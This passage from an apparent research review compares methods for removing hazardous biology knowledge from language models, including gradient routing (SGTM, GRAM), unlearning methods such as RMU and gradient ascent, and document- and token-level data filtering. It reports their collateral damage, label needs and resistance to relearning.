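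Wybitul and colleagues trained six models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens, of which 3.7% were biology. They applied SGTM during the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of training steps. They used SGTM only to control entanglement, so unlike Shilov and colleagues, they did not delete the subnetwork afterwards.

To measure entanglement, the researchers averaged each test passage's final-layer activations into one vector of unit length. The passages on each subject form a cloud of points, and three measures compare the clouds for two subjects. The variance entanglement score compares the spread within each cloud to the distance between them. Maximum mean discrepancy uses a kernel function to measure how far apart the two distributions are. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both clouds onto 512 random directions and calculates how far the points would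 have to move to turn one cloud into the other. All three measure geometry at a single layer, so they do not test whether the subjects are functionally separate.

All three showed biology moving away from the other subjects as the share of SGTM steps rose, with most of the change between 40% and 60%. The learning-rate schedule may explain this jump. The rate falls along a cosine curve, and if it ends near zero, the last 40% of steps account for about a tenth of the learning rate summed over training, while the last 60% account for about a third. In effect, the experiment is closer to a comparison of two groups of models than of six evenly spaced levels.

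The team then applied three unlearning methods to each model and compared the damage once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.5. The ratios below compare the model trained without SGTM to the most separated models.

| Unlearning method | How it works | Damage to unrelated subjects | Damage to medicine, chemistry and earth science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Raises the loss on biology, mainly on words the model predicts confidently, while training on other text | About 4 times as high | About 4 times as high |
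| Weight divergence regularisation | Trains on other text while pushing the weights away from their starting values | About 1.3 times as high, with overlapping errors | Slightly higher, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | Moves biology activations towards random vectors | About 4 times as high, but very small in every model | No clear difference |

The last column is the closest parallel to removing virology and keeping the rest of biology. The unlearning methods did not train on these neighbouring subjects, so nothing protected the subjects from damage, but separation still clearly reduced the damage under gradient ascent. For RMU, Wybitul and colleagues suspect that the damage was too small to rank the models. On unrelated subjects, RMU's results were also the least consistent with the theory, since the model with 20% SGTM did about as well as the most separated models.

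Every model had the same data and unlearning methods, so this is the best evidence so far that a model's internal organisation affects collateral damage. But it does not prove that entanglement is the cause. SGTM is designed to concentrate biology knowledge in a small set of weights, and gradient ascent may do less damage only because its largest changes fall on those weights. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training could change properties besides entanglement.

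The comparison has other weaknesses. Biology separated from neighbouring subjects only about two-thirds as much as from unrelated ones. Neighbouring and unrelated subjects also separated slightly from each other, although SGTM treated them alike. The five random seeds varied only the unlearning, not the original training, so the result at each level of separation comes from one trained model. "Equal forgetting" means an equal rise from each model's own starting loss, so the models may have ended with different knowledge of biology.

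### Training knowledge into a removable part

Shilov and colleagues developed SGTM to remove knowledge directly. After training, they set the biology subnetwork's weights to zero. They compared the resulting model with two models trained on filtered data. One used a weak filter that dropped only biology articles, and the other used a strict filter that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science.

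SGTM removed more biology than either filter. On the neighbouring subjects, the SGTM model did worse than the weakly filtered model but better than the strictly filtered one. It therefore kept some medicine and chemistry that the strict filter discarded, while learning less biology from articles on those subjects than the weakly filtered model did. On general subjects, it performed like an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computing power.

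SGTM's main advantage is that it tolerates missing labels. Once labelled examples have concentrated a subject in the reserved weights, unlabelled examples mostly change those weights too. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the subject to remove. In one test, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model did only as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. However, this was an easy case, because Spanish and English share far less than virology and cell biology do.

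Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, took the idea to larger models and more realistic subjects. Their method, GRAM, adds small MLP modules beside the main MLP in each layer, one for each restricted subject. A layer's output is the sum of the main MLP and whichever modules are switched on:

output = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h), with each m either 0 or 1

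Text about virology always updates the virology module, but only sometimes updates the shared weights. In the 800-million-parameter model, half of the virology batches updated the shared weights. Updating them more often makes the model better at virology when the module is on, but also leaves more virology knowledge in the model when the module is off. The other modules in that model covered cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

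In a smaller test on children's stories, Roland and colleagues scored each model by the fraction of a standard training run needed to match its loss. With one topic's module switched on at a time, GRAM scored 0.94 on general stories and 0.95 on the retained topics, while models trained separately on filtered data scored 0.96 on both. In one example, a removed topic scored 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering. From 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering, and removal became more effective with scale. But the general score in this comparison averages over web text, code and scientific papers, so it may not show whether the models kept ordinary biology closely related to virology.

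Routing can also target behaviour. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses removable adapters to hold unwanted behaviour that models as large as Qwen3-8B pick up during reinforcement learning.

### Filtering the training data

The most direct approach is to filter hazardous text out of the training data. Filtering meets the strict definition of unlearning because the model has been trained without the forget set. How much useful text is lost depends on how well the filter distinguishes it from hazardous text. Shilov and colleagues report that the hazardous-biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) caught 98% of its targets, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Filtering with it removed over 8% of the training data. If the same precision held across the whole corpus, more than half of the discarded text was harmless.

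Filtering whole documents is imprecise, since a history of a hospital may contain one paragraph about drug doses. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, using medicine as a stand-in for more dangerous subjects. In one version, the model reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

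Token filtering preserved more biology than document filtering for the same loss of medical knowledge. Replacing medical tokens left the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on MMLU's biology questions. However, Rathi and Radford counted MMLU's virology questions as medicine, so they meant to remove virology too. The experiment shows that a model can lose virology and keep other biology, but it doesn't show whether a model can lose the hazardous part of virology and keep the harmless part.

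Their filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did. This eases the worry that removing medical knowledge might leave a model unable to recognise the questions it should refuse.

The methods differ in the labels they need, how well they resist relearning, and how far researchers have scaled them. The token counts below come from Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment and show how much biology text each model needed to match the loss of an unfiltered model.

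| Method | Labels | Resistance to relearning | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | A forget set and a retain set | 13 million tokens | 34 billion parameters (first version) |
| SGTM | Topic labels for documents, which can miss many examples | 92 million tokens | 254 million |
| GRAM | Topic labels for documents, which can be incomplete | About the same as filtering, and better than unlearning | 5 billion |
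| Document filtering | Accurate labels for the whole corpus | 85 million tokens (weak) or 92 million (strict) | 6.9 billion |
| Token filtering | A label for every token, with a stricter filter to make up for errors | About 10 times that of a leading unlearning method | 1.8 billion |

The Wikipedia experiment's corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the filtered and SGTM models had to relearn much of the subject from scratch. The RMU model needed less than a tenth of that amount, which suggests that it had kept most of its knowledge. Someone with enough text and computing power can still teach any of these models the subject again.

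### Limits that remain

Separation during training avoids one limit on later edits, which have to work with whatever structure the model happened to learn. Wybitul and colleagues' six models were trained on the same articles, with the same association between biology and medicine, yet unlearning damaged some much less than others. The bound on unlearning in image generators ties the damage to overlap inside the model, which training can reduce. But the bounds on erasing a correlated concept depend on the data, so they apply however the model was trained.

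Training cannot stop one subject from depending on another. Shilov and colleagues' weak filter dropped only articles labelled as biology, but the model also became worse at medicine, chemistry and earth science, evidently because it had been learning some of those subjects from biology articles. Yoon and colleagues' definition requires this loss, and a better biology filter would not prevent it. A developer could reduce it only by adding other text that teaches the same useful material.

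These experiments also don't test whether a model can work out hazardous knowledge it never learned. The models have at most 6.9 billion parameters and reason poorly compared with current frontier systems, which would be much better at deriving a missing step from general biology. A user can also supply hazardous text in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues note that filtered models are vulnerable to this, and they expect models trained with SGTM to be vulnerable too.

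Developers also have to choose which subjects to filter before training. Filtering cannot repair an existing model, so correcting a poor choice means training again. GRAM reduces the need for retraining, because one training run produces a model whose modules can be turned on for some users and off for others. For example, the virology module could be on for a vaccine researcher and off for the public. But that module would still contain knowledge useful for both vaccine research and weapons, so the developer must still decide whom to trust with both.
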